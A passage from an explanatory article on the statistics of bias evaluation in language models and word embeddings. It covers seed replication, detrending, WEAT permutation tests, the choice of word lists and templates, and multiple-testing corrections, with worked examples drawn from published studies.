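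The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.2 points. Its calculation groups results by hiring scenario and does not treat the ten models as a sample from a wider population. A simple alternative is to count each model's shift as one observation. With the rounded coefficients in the paper's appendix, this method gives an average of -3.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2. The 95 percent interval runs from about -6 to -1, and the p-value is about 0.02.

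This still favours a general effect, but the standard error is six times larger. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each shift, gives p = 0.11. The ten models may also provide less information than ten independent ones, because developers often use the same public data and similar training methods. Bone and colleagues suggest this overlap as a reason why different models might share the same biases.

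The researchers also examined four stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed above 9. The preference for women was 2.6 points before and after fine-tuning, and a 2-point preference for Black applicants disappeared. Whether fine-tuning increased bias in this model therefore depends on the group, and the researchers caution against inferring much from a single model.

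### Using one number per run

The most reliable remedy is to repeat the training and make each run one observation:

1. Train the model several times with different seeds. The seeds should change the order of the data as well as the starting weights, since Ganesh and colleagues found that runs with the same order can look misleadingly alike.
2. Measure bias at the same checkpoints in every run.
3. Reduce each run to one number that answers the question. For a trend this could be the slope of the bias score over the epochs, or the last score minus the first. Researchers should choose it before they see the results.
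4. Test whether the average of these numbers differs from zero, or compare the averages of two training methods.

In an invented example, a team trains a model six times for five epochs each. The slopes of the bias score, in percentage points per epoch, are 1.4, 0.6, 1.9, -0.3, 1.1 and 0.7. Their average is 0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.76, so the standard error is 0.76/sqrt(6) = 0.31. With five degrees of freedom, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 1.7 and p is 0.03.

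The team has 30 bias scores but only six observations, one slope per run. Autocorrelation within each run no longer invalidates the test, because the test doesn't assume that checkpoints from the same run are independent. If drift makes the slopes unreliable, they will vary more from run to run and the interval will widen.

The t-test assumes that the slopes vary roughly normally, and six values are too few to confirm this. A permutation test can flip the signs of whole slopes instead. Of the 64 possible sign combinations, four give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p is 4/64, or 0.06. With five runs this test could never reach the 5 percent level, and with six it does so only if all the slopes have the same sign.

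A test on only a few seeds also has limited power. If the true average slope equals one standard deviation of the slopes, a t-test detects it about 40 percent of the time with five runs and about 80 percent with ten. The ten seeds per size in PolyPythias are therefore enough to detect a strong, consistent trend, but a test on them could easily miss a modest one.

Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model ten times. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, and it supports a claim about how that fine-tuning affects that base model. The results could differ for another base model, even one trained the same way with a different seed. A team with only one run can still compare two checkpoints across many prompts and plot every score, as long as it describes the trend as something that happened in that run.

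### Removing shared trends

Many studies test whether bias changes together with something else during training, such as accuracy or a second bias measure. Both quantities may change simply because training is progressing. To account for this, researchers can detrend the data by fitting a line or curve to each series over time and subtracting it, then correlate what is left. They can also correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next, which is called differencing.

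*Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), is a good example to follow for this kind of analysis, although it does not study bias. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs per combination, for a total of 90 runs. They examined whether the gap between training and validation accuracy grows with a measure of how differently individual training examples affect the model's weights.

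Li and colleagues calculated a separate correlation within each run, then counted the runs as replicates. They repeated the analysis with several ways of removing time trends:

| Data correlated within each run | Average correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.84 | 90 of 90 |
| After removing a straight line | 0.77 | 89 of 90 |
| After removing a quadratic curve | 0.47 | 82 of 90 |
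| After removing a logarithmic curve | 0.44 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 of 90 |

The correlation weakens considerably once the team removes a curve, so much of the original 0.84 may arise because both quantities follow similar paths during training. It remains positive in most runs under every method, which a single run could not have shown. The average for one-epoch changes is especially useful because a slow shared drift barely affects it.

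The 90 runs cover three models and six tasks, not a random sample of all possible fine-tuning, so the evidence is strong for new seeds of the same model and task combinations and weaker for new models. The results also vary by model. With a quadratic curve removed, the correlation was positive in all 30 runs of one model but in only 24 of 30 for another.

A bias study could follow the same plan with the bias score in place of the accuracy gap. It could also run a permutation test that shuffles whole runs, which keeps each series in time order. The researchers would pair the bias scores from one seed with the accuracy scores from another and recompute the average correlation. If the two scores move together only because every run follows the same schedule, mismatched pairs should correlate about as strongly as the real ones. Six runs of the same model allow 720 ways to match the two sets of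 scores.

Both ways of removing trends have drawbacks. Subtracting a straight line from a random walk does not make its values independent, because the remaining values are still correlated with each other. Differencing makes them independent if the walk is pure, but as Zhu and Xie point out, it changes the question from whether two levels are related to whether their changes are. Five checkpoints also leave only four changes, too few for the exact two-sided Spearman test to reach the 5 percent level.

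Neither method helps much with the simplest question, whether bias rises over training. Detrending removes the rise. The average of the four changes is the last score minus the first, divided by four, so the three checkpoints in between don't affect it.

### Effective sample size

Another approach keeps the single run but gives its checkpoints less weight. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is φ, and it fades by the same factor with each further step, then n scores estimate an average about as precisely as

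n × (1-φ)/(1+φ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 154 checkpoints, it is about 51 when φ is 0.5 and about 8 when φ is 0.9. For the correlation between two unrelated series, a similar formula replaces φ with the product of their two autocorrelations. If both are 0.9, then 154 pairs of scores are worth about 16.

The formula requires evenly spaced checkpoints and a series that varies around a stable average. Many bias scores change most at the start of training, when the PolyPythias checkpoints are also much closer together than they are later. For a random walk, φ is 1 and the formula gives zero, so the correction does not apply, however many checkpoints the run has.

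Researchers must also estimate φ, usually from the same scores. In a short series, the estimate tends to be too low by roughly (1+3φ)/n. With five checkpoints and a true φ of 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.5, so the typical estimate is near zero and the correlated scores look independent. The correction is therefore least reliable for studies with the fewest checkpoints. In a long, stable run, it can give a reasonable margin of error for that run's average bias, but that margin will not include the differences between seeds that Tang and Jiang found.

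## What does a p-value from a short word list tell us?

The 100 single-epoch tests in the example study avoid the problem of dependent checkpoints because their observations are words or prompts. But researchers usually pick those words by hand and often use only a few, which limits what we can conclude from the p-value.

WEAT, one of the study's two measures, works on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers). Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

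### How WEAT works

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), adapted WEAT from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasantness. WEAT uses two equally long lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B:

1. For each target word w, compute its association s(w) = (average cosine with the words in A) - (average cosine with the words in B).
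2. The test statistic is the sum of s(w) over X minus the sum of s(w) over Y.
3. Divide all the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and recompute the statistic each time. The one-sided p-value is the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the real lists.
4. The effect size is d = (average s(w) in X - average s(w) in Y) / (standard deviation of s(w) over all the target words).

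Suppose X contains math, algebra and geometry, Y contains poetry, literature and symphony, and A and B contain male and female words. The target words come from longer example lists in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), but the scores are invented. The math words have associations of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, and the arts words have 0.03, -0.04 and -0.05. The statistic is 0.18 - (-0.06) = 0.24.

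Six words have 20 equal splits. Only the split that swaps the 0.02 and the 0.03 gives a larger statistic, so p is 1/20, or 0.05, by the definition in step 3.

That definition is flawed because it leaves out the real split. If all the math words scored above all the arts words, no split would give a larger statistic and p would be 0. An exact permutation test can't give a p-value of 0, since the real split is always one of the possible ones. The correct count includes every split at least as extreme as the real one, which makes the example's p-value 2/20, or 0.10.

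### The smallest attainable p-value

Two lists of n words can be pooled and split into two equal lists in (2n)!/(n!·n!) ways. The p-value is smallest when only the real split gives a result as extreme as the one observed, and it then equals 1 divided by the number of splits.

| Words in each target list | Equal splits | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
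| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

With three words in each target list, p cannot fall below 0.05, however strong the association. Longer attribute lists do not lower this limit, because the test reshuffles only the target words.

A two-sided test doubles these minimums. Some researchers instead read a one-sided test in both directions. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), for example, explains that a one-sided p-value above 0.95 with a negative effect size means the association is significant if the target lists are swapped. This is correct, but accepting results in either direction at the 5 percent level raises the false positive rate to about 10 percent.

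The shortest target lists that Caliskan and colleagues used had six words each, which allow 924 splits, so the minimum p-value was not a problem for them. It can be a problem for a study that creates four-word lists for a new group, especially if it has to correct for many tests.

### Why the effect size has a ceiling

Caliskan and colleagues cite the usual benchmarks for Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But Cohen's d divides by the variation within each group, while WEAT divides by the variation across both lists combined, including the gap between them.

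Suppose every word in X has an association of 0.01 and every word in Y has -0.01. The gap between the averages is 0.02, and every word is 0.01 from the overall average, so the standard deviation is 0.01 and d is 2. This is the maximum, because variation within the lists would increase the standard deviation without widening the gap. If all the associations were ten times stronger, d would still be 2. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, so the maximum is 1.83 for three-word lists and 1.94 for eight-word lists.

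Short lists also produce large effect sizes by chance. If a researcher splits the words at random into two lists of n words each, d (calculated with the sample standard deviation) averages zero and has a standard deviation of sqrt(2/n). That is 0.82 for three-word lists, 0.5 for eight and 0.28 for 25, so a "large" effect of 0.8 is unremarkable with three words per list. In the example above, d calculated this way is 1.39, even though p is 0.10.

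*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that a larger d doesn't always come with a smaller p-value. Using eight names per list, Caliskan and colleagues found that male and female names differed in their association with career and family words by d = 1.81, with p around 0.001. Using 32 names per list, they found that European American and African American names differed in pleasantness by only d = 1.41, but p was around 0.00000001.

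*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) treats a larger effect size as a sign of "more severe" stereotyping if the result is significant. The formula does not support this. A d near 2 means that the two lists barely overlap, which can happen even when all the associations are tiny. The effect size also does not measure how a system built on the embedding would affect people, and other research has found that such scores are poor predictors of bias in applications.

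*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that a non-significant WEAT result cannot prove that a model lacks a stereotype.

### Is the test too weak or too ready to find bias?

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* that permutation tests have too little power when word lists are short. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia and measured how much more closely each occupation in a set was associated with eight female words than with eight male ones. They then computed a p-value for each occupation by reshuffling the gendered words. After they corrected for multiple tests, only the two occupations with the highest female scores remained significant.

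The likely reason for this is that words such as "she", "hers" and "daughter" appear in different contexts, so an occupation's similarity to them varies widely even within one gender. The smallest attainable p-value doesn't explain it, because two lists of eight words allow a two-sided p-value as low as 2/12,870, or 0.00016, which would remain significant after even a strict correction for 50 occupations.

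Valentini and colleagues propose a test that counts words in the text directly. Suppose an occupation appears 400 times near female words and 100 times near male words, and the two sets of gendered words are equally common. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. The standard error of the logarithm is approximately

sqrt(1/400 + 1/100) = 0.11

which gives a 95 percent interval of about 3.2 to 5.0 for the ratio. This is an odds-ratio test, and it found a significant gender association for most of the occupations. The published version, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), reports a similar contrast for androgynous first names. Only one name was significant at the 10 percent level under the permutation test, compared with most of them under the odds-ratio test.

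The odds-ratio test gains much of its power from treating every co-occurrence as an independent observation. But a single article about one nurse may contain "she" and "nurse" dozens of times, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. In a corpus of a billion words, the test will also detect differences too small to matter.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue the opposite, that WEAT overestimates bias. They define a word as unbiased if its co-occurrence statistics are the same for two attribute words, such as "male" and "female". They prove that WEAT can still find an association in common types of embedding that reproduce these statistics perfectly.

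The problem is that the cosine divides the inner product of two word vectors by their lengths, and a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral target word has a vector of length 1 and an inner product of 1.2 with each of two attribute words. If the attribute vectors have lengths 2 and 3, the cosines are 0.6 and 0.4. The neutral word then has an association of 0.2 with the first attribute, only because the attribute words differ in frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this to matter less for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, than for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

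They also show how easily the choice of words can change the result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when the attribute words are "man" and "woman". With one word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or -2.

They describe both results as highly significant, with p-values of 0.0, but that claim depends on the flawed count. Two target words can be split in only two ways, so the smallest valid p-value is 1/2, and the difference between "door" and "curtain" could never be significant in a correct permutation test. The reversal is still real, and it is a good reason not to trust a single pair of attribute words.

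The two complaints are compatible. Valentini and colleagues are concerned with random error, which longer lists reduce. Ethayarajh and colleagues are concerned with a systematic error, which longer lists with the same imbalance in frequency would only make more significant. Each test also covers a different source of random variation:

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT's permutation test | how the target words divide into two lists | attribute words, embedding, training text |
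| Reshuffling the gendered words | how those words divide into two lists | occupation, embedding, training text |
| Odds-ratio test | how often words happen to appear together | all the word lists |
| Retraining with new seeds | the embedding | all the word lists, training text |

The 2023 version says that useful tests should capture "the variability that really matters", but which variability matters depends on the claim. The odds-ratio test suits a claim about particular words in a body of text, and is intended for text, not for models. If the claim is that a model associates mathematics with men, variation between words matters too, because eight words must represent the whole subject.

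WEAT's permutation test can also give p-values that are too small, even for the variation it does cover. It assumes that target words are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but "algebra" and "geometry" have similar vectors because they share a topic. If one of them lies slightly closer to some attribute list, the other probably does too. Suppose that, for an attribute with no real connection to either topic, associations within a list have a correlation of 0.3. A one-sided test on two eight-word lists would then be significant about 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Autocorrelation between checkpoints causes the same problem.

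### Other word lists could give other answers

A permutation test reshuffles the words the researcher chose, so it can't show what would have happened with different ones. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited studies of bias. Seven of the studies reused lists from earlier work, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear.

Some lists had obvious problems. A list of unpleasant words included "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which may appear more often in text about some groups for reasons other than prejudice. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so using it to test whether a model associates women with domestic work would be partly circular.

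Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a researcher who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on 20 resampled versions each of a collection of romance reviews and a collection of history and biography reviews. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to an average of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but their results varied so much in the history and biography reviews that the choice of list could change the conclusion about which genre portrayed women more negatively.

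They advise comparing several lists for the same concept and publishing every word. The spread between lists is a better guide to this uncertainty than a p-value from any single list, although lists copied from the same earlier study will agree more than independent ones would.

### When word frequency looks like prejudice

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, provide the clearest example of a significant WEAT result with a misleading cause. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They first trained one embedding on tweets from all the areas, then trained it further on 500,000 tweets from each area to get a local version. For each area, they ran a WEAT with African American and European American names and pleasant and unpleasant words, repeated the process five times and averaged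 the scores.

They compared these scores with five other measures related to racial prejudice in the same areas. The table gives the standardised coefficients, first with no controls, then with controls such as poverty, education and population, and finally controlling only for the share of names in local tweets that were distinctively Black.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Name frequency |
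|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | -0.19 | -0.10 | -0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -0.23 | -0.18 | -0.08 |
| Residential segregation | -0.19 | -0.12 | -0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns are significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the last column is. Van Loon and colleagues explain that embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones and common words near positive ones. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, so WEAT finds more anti-Black bias there. The negative coefficients in the first column already suggested a problem, since areas with more racial resentment appeared to have less biased language.

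The explanation is convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.22 to 0.06. It is weaker for residential segregation, where the coefficient is -0.12 with either set of controls and only its significance changes.

A controlled experiment in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) supports the general point. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while "she" stayed near 3.5 million. After they retrained the embeddings, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess" in GloVe, the type of embedding that Caliskan and colleagues used. Even when the researchers shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which destroys their meaningful contexts but keeps their frequencies, similarity still depended on frequency.

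Researchers can reduce the problem by matching their lists for frequency or by using a measure based on word counts. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that a count-based measure had no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards male bias throughout. If the embeddings take little compute to train, researchers could also retrain them on shuffled text and check whether the bias score remains.

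### Templates and names in language models

Current language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so researchers who adapt WEAT to them must also choose sentences. Other studies test the model's answers to prompts instead of its vectors, usually by inserting group labels or names into a few templates. The templates and names have the same role as the word list.

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) compared four WEAT-style methods for language models. They found that bias scores changed substantially with design choices, such as whether a test used names or group terms, and whether it used templates or real sentences from Reddit. They also found a coding error in the original sentence-based version of WEAT that made it extract the wrong vectors from the model ELMo. In their corrected replication, the effect size for gender and career changed from -0.38 to 1.38. A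 permutation test on the original vectors could not have revealed the error.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) show in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that a whole family of templates can share a fault. They fine-tuned ten language models, with five seeds each, to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They tested the models on three sets of templates that mention one of six racial groups. One set adds a racial label to neutral job descriptions, as in "a White cartoonist".

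On the first template set, most of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative significantly more often when the sentences mentioned White people than on average across the groups. Results on the other two sets were broadly similar, though the gaps were smaller or less consistent. The pattern also appeared when the team prompted models to classify the sentences without fine-tuning.

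Taken literally, these results mean that the models are biased against White people. Kohankhaki and colleagues think the templates are a more likely cause. English text often mentions a person's race when the person is not White and leaves it out otherwise, so "a White cartoonist" is a more unusual phrase than "a cartoonist". The models may be reacting to the odd wording.

The team has not confirmed this explanation. Doing so would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently. The models are also fairly small and old by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. But the statistical lesson doesn't depend on the explanation. The 95 percent intervals cover variation between five runs, not between possible templates. Using three template sets helps less than it seems, because all three state race explicitly. It would be better to compare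 each labelled sentence with the same sentence without a label, as the team suggests for future work.

Names can signal gender without an explicit label, but they also differ in other ways. The hiring audit of Mary and James had 100 scenarios but only one name for each gender. Its p-value of 0.041 is evidence that the model treats these two names differently, but the audit cannot separate the effect of gender from differences in how common the names are or in the ages and backgrounds they suggest. If the name is the unit of analysis, there are only two ways to assign the names to the genders, however many scenarios the audit includes.

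Suppose the researcher repeats the audit with four men's names and four women's names, using the same 100 scenarios for each. The model says yes to the men's names 66, 62, 60 and 49 times and to the women's names 55, 52, 50 and 47 times. The average gap is about eight percentage points. A test that treats all 800 answers as independent observations gives a two-sided p-value of 0.02. Reshuffling the gender labels across the eight names gives 8/70, or 0.11, because one man's name got fewer yes answers than three of the women's names.

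The second p-value is the one that matters for a claim about men's and women's names in general, and it is not strong evidence of a gap. The same average gap with a similar spread would probably be significant with eight names per gender. The result would still apply only to scenarios like the 100 the researcher wrote, because the researcher used the same ones for every name.

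## How do group pairs, epochs and measures multiply false positives?

A 5 percent risk of a false positive may be acceptable for a single test, but the example study runs 120 tests: 20 for trends over training and 100 for gaps at single epochs.

### The arithmetic for independent tests

Let α be the significance cut-off and m the number of tests. If no bias exists and each test has a false positive rate of exactly α, the study will have mα false positives on average. If the tests are also independent, each one avoids a false positive with probability 1-α, and all of them do so with probability (1-α)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

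1 - (1-α)^m

| Tests at the 5 percent level | Average number of false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |

If the team finds five significant gaps in its 100 single-epoch tests, it has found as many as an unbiased model would produce on average. When some of the biases are real, fewer tests can produce false positives. With 40 real gaps, the other 60 tests would produce three false positives on average.

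The table is calculated for tests with a true false positive rate of 5 percent, but the rate is often different in small studies. The exact Spearman test on five independent scores has a rate of 1.7 percent, so 20 trend tests would give 0.33 false positives on average and a 29 percent chance of at least one. If the scores drift like random walks, the rate is 12.5 percent, and 20 tests would give 2.5 false positives on average.

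### Why false findings come in clusters

The average number of false positives is mα whether or not the tests are independent, but the chance of at least one false positive depends on how the tests are related. Tests on group pairs are never fully independent, because each of the five groups belongs to four of the ten pairs.

Suppose a model answers yes about 62 percent of the time for each of five groups, and a researcher tests each group with 100 different prompts. By bad luck, group A's prompts get only 50 yes answers, while the other groups get 61, 64, 65 and 66. A gap of about 14 points is significant at this sample size, so A differs significantly from three of the four other groups. All three differences come from the same unlucky set of prompts, so they are not three independent confirmations of a bias against A.

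The next table compares the formula for independent tests with the actual chance of at least one false positive among all pairs. It assumes that the groups have equal, independent and roughly normal errors and that the standard errors are reliable.

| Groups | Pairs | Chance if the pairs were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
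| 8 | 28 | 76% | 51% |

With five groups, fewer studies have false positives than the formula predicts, but those that do have more of them. The average across all studies is still 0.5, so the 29 percent with any false positives must average 1.75 each, compared with 1.25 if the tests were independent.

The example study has two measures, so it runs 20 tests at each epoch. If the errors of the two measures are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a given epoch is 49 percent, compared with 64 percent if all 20 tests were independent.

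The chance of at least one false positive across all 100 tests depends on how much the errors change from epoch to epoch. It would be 97 percent if the errors were independent between epochs, and 49 percent if every epoch repeated the same errors. In the second case, about half of such studies would have no false positives and the rest would have about ten each. Significance at all five epochs is therefore weak confirmation of a gap if the team used the same prompts each time.

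### Comparisons that never reach the paper

A paper can report a single p-value and still have a multiple testing problem. Suppose a team looks at the gaps for all ten pairs and tests only the widest. The widest gap is significant whenever any gap is, so this test has a false positive rate of 29 percent.

Reporting whichever of two independent measures is statistically significant also raises the false positive rate, from 5 to about 10 percent. Testing one pair at five epochs and reporting only the most biased epoch can raise it to 23 percent. A team that picks the pair, measure and epoch after seeing the results could have a rate as high as 97 percent.

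The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Their main point is that it can happen to an honest researcher who runs only one test. For example, a researcher notices that group A has a low score, thinks of a plausible reason why the training data might disadvantage A, and tests that gap. If group D had scored low instead, she would probably have found an equally plausible reason and tested D. Her p-value is valid only if she would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

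Researchers face many such choices in bias studies, including whether to merge small groups, how to count refusals and whether to drop an odd checkpoint. They can avoid the problem by making these choices in advance, or by choosing a comparison with one set of prompts and testing it with a fresh set.

### The gap between the highest and lowest group

Audits with many groups often report the difference between the highest and lowest score. This gap is misleading on its own because some groups will score higher than others by chance. Even with no bias, the average gap is above zero and grows with the number of groups.

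If a model says yes 60 percent of the time for every group and each group gets 100 prompts, the average gap between the highest and lowest group is 5.5 percentage points with two groups, 11.4 with five and 13.9 with eight. With 1,000 prompts per group, the average gap for five groups drops to 3.6 points. An audit of eight religions will therefore tend to show a wider gap than an audit of two genders, even if the model is equally fair in both.

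Martorell and colleagues deal with this problem in PowerBench by measuring how large a gap between languages would arise by chance. They gave each model the same requests in eight languages and measured the gap between the language it refused most and the one it refused least. For a baseline, they shuffled each request's eight verdicts among the languages at random, recomputed the gap, and repeated this thousands of times. A request refused in three languages is still refused in three after the shuffle, but which three is random, so the baseline accounts for models refusing some requests much more than others.

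Measured as an odds ratio, the observed gap between the most and least refused language was 1.48 to 1.99 times the shuffled baseline, depending on the type of request. But the ranking of languages by refusal rate differed from model to model. Averaged over models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between languages.

A bias score that ignores direction has the same flaw. PowerBench's bias score counts only changed verdicts. If an unbiased model changes four verdicts, the absolute value of this score averages 0.375. With 20 changes, as in the hiring audit, it averages 0.18.

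Martorell and colleagues subtract this expected value. To check the method, they swapped the roles of two neutral countries, where no consistent bias should appear. The average excess was -0.004. When they swapped countries on the American and Chinese sides in requests that shift power, the average was 0.14.

Subtracting a baseline is better for showing that some gap exists than for estimating its size. If a model's refusal rate for prompts in one language really is 20 percentage points higher than for all the others, chance adds only a little to the observed gap, and subtracting the whole baseline would understate the bias.

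### Five significant results in 720 tests

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested whether a language model answers exam questions better or worse when told that it is, for example, a woman or a refugee. They used four models and 18 subjects, with 100 multiple-choice questions per subject. For each model and subject, they compared one pair of sexes, six pairs of ethnicities and three pairs of migrant types, which made 10 × 4 × 18 = 720 tests.

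Only five results were significant. If every test had a false positive rate of exactly 5 percent, chance alone would have produced 36.

The number is probably low because the test can return only certain p-values. The team used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that the model gets right under one persona and wrong under the other. The exact version treats each of these questions as a coin toss, like the test in the hiring audit. When there are few such questions, its false positive rate can be far below 5 percent.

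| Questions where the result changed | Least lopsided significant split | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4.1% |

The personas seem to have changed few results. One model, Qwen 2.5 Plus, got 95 or 96 geography questions right under every persona. If each of the 720 comparisons had involved eight changed results, exact tests would have given five or six false positives, so the five significant results are no evidence of bias. They were also scattered over different models, subjects and groups, with no common direction.

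But these tests could easily have missed a small bias. If a persona changed the result on five questions, the exact test could not detect the effect even if the model did worse on all five. Combining the 18 subjects would give 1,800 questions per comparison and much more power.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Two of the five results stayed significant. But they multiplied only by the number of pairs within each type of persona, which is six for ethnicity, three for migrant type and one for sex, so the 72 comparisons of men and women were not corrected. Correcting for all 720 tests would require a p-value below 0.00007, which in the exact test takes at least 15 changed results, even if all of them are in the same direction.

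In a second experiment, the models judged whether a user's answer was correct. Wherever results for men and women differed significantly, the models accepted women's answers more often, even wrong ones. This consistency is more persuasive than the number of significant results, because false positives from independent tests would tend to go in both directions.

The third experiment tested advice on what salary to request, with 30 responses for each persona and job. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Overlap between the pairs cannot explain such a large excess. However, each set of 30 responses answers the same prompt, so the result applies only to that wording and those jobs.

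The team also combined the personas with the highest average salaries into a "Male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "Female Hispanic refugee". Testing these two on the original responses would have been circular, so the team generated new ones. The male persona got significantly higher salary advice in 35 of 40 comparisons. Using new responses protects against selecting a gap that was only random variation. But the team chose these two personas because they were extreme, so the size of the gap doesn't show what a typical user would experience.

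### Thirty-six correlations between types of bias

*Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) studied a language model trained further on new tweets every quarter. It measured nine types of bias in each quarterly version and correlated each pair of types, which gives 36 correlations. The highest was 0.73, between racial and gender bias, and the lowest was -0.81, between racial and sexual orientation bias.

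Whether these are surprising depends on the number of models. The scores cover quarterly versions from March 2020 to September 2022, which makes 11 models. The published standard deviations and standard errors also fit 11 models better than 12.

With 11 independent observations, a single correlation is significant if its absolute value exceeds 0.602. Among 36 unrelated pairs, about two would pass this threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests raises the threshold to about 0.835, which neither reported correlation (0.73 and -0.81) reaches. The correction raises the p-value for 0.73 from about 0.011 to 0.39, and the p-value for -0.81 from about 0.0025 to 0.09. The stronger correlation narrowly misses significance, since one more model would have lowered the corrected threshold to about 0.81.

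Zhou and colleagues name five pairs with correlations beyond 0.65 in either direction, and chance would give about one if the observations were independent. But each quarterly version continues from earlier training, so the observations are not independent and chance could produce more. Three of the five pairs involve racial bias, which could simply mean that this score drifted over time.

Racial bias had strong positive correlations with both gender bias and religious bias on the first benchmark, but both correlations were negative when the same models were tested on a second one. The two benchmarks define racial bias somewhat differently, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the results do not support a general claim that racial and gender bias rise and fall together in these models.

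### Does WEAT predict bias in applications?

Looking for a consistent pattern can be more useful than counting significant results. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) asked whether WEAT scores predict the bias of systems built on word embeddings. They made many versions of each embedding by strengthening or weakening its bias, built a system on each version, and correlated the systems' bias with the embeddings' WEAT scores. The systems either matched pronouns to people or detected hate speech.

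The team ran 32 such experiments, with different word lists, languages, types of embedding and measures of accuracy. At the 5 percent level, chance would produce one or two significant correlations. The team also looked separately at two methods of changing the bias, which raises the number of correlations to 96 and the average number of false positives to about five.

The correlations were scattered. Pronoun systems built on word2vec embeddings showed a moderate positive correlation, but those built on fastText embeddings showed none. For English hate speech, one method of changing the bias gave a positive correlation and the other a negative one. In the Spanish data on bias against migrants, only one combination of embedding, method and accuracy measure showed a positive correlation, which the team dismissed as probably noise.

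Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether any relationship held across all conditions, and concluded that none did. They could have reported only the positive results as evidence that WEAT works. Requiring a relationship to hold across all conditions protects well against false positives, but it can miss one that exists only under particular conditions.

Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the WEAT lists and the applications often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun test is about occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding, using both the standard lists and words taken from the test data.

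For the pronoun test, the correlation with WEAT was between 0.83 and 0.91 when the words matched, and between -0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists. For hate speech, the correlations were weak even with matching words.

Katô and Miyao report 192 p-values, including those for a second embedding measure. All 24 p-values for the pronoun test with matching words are 0.0002, low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 192 tests. Of the other 168, only one is below 0.05, although chance would produce about eight on average. Such a low count is unsurprising when tests share the same embeddings, because false positives then tend to occur together or not at all.

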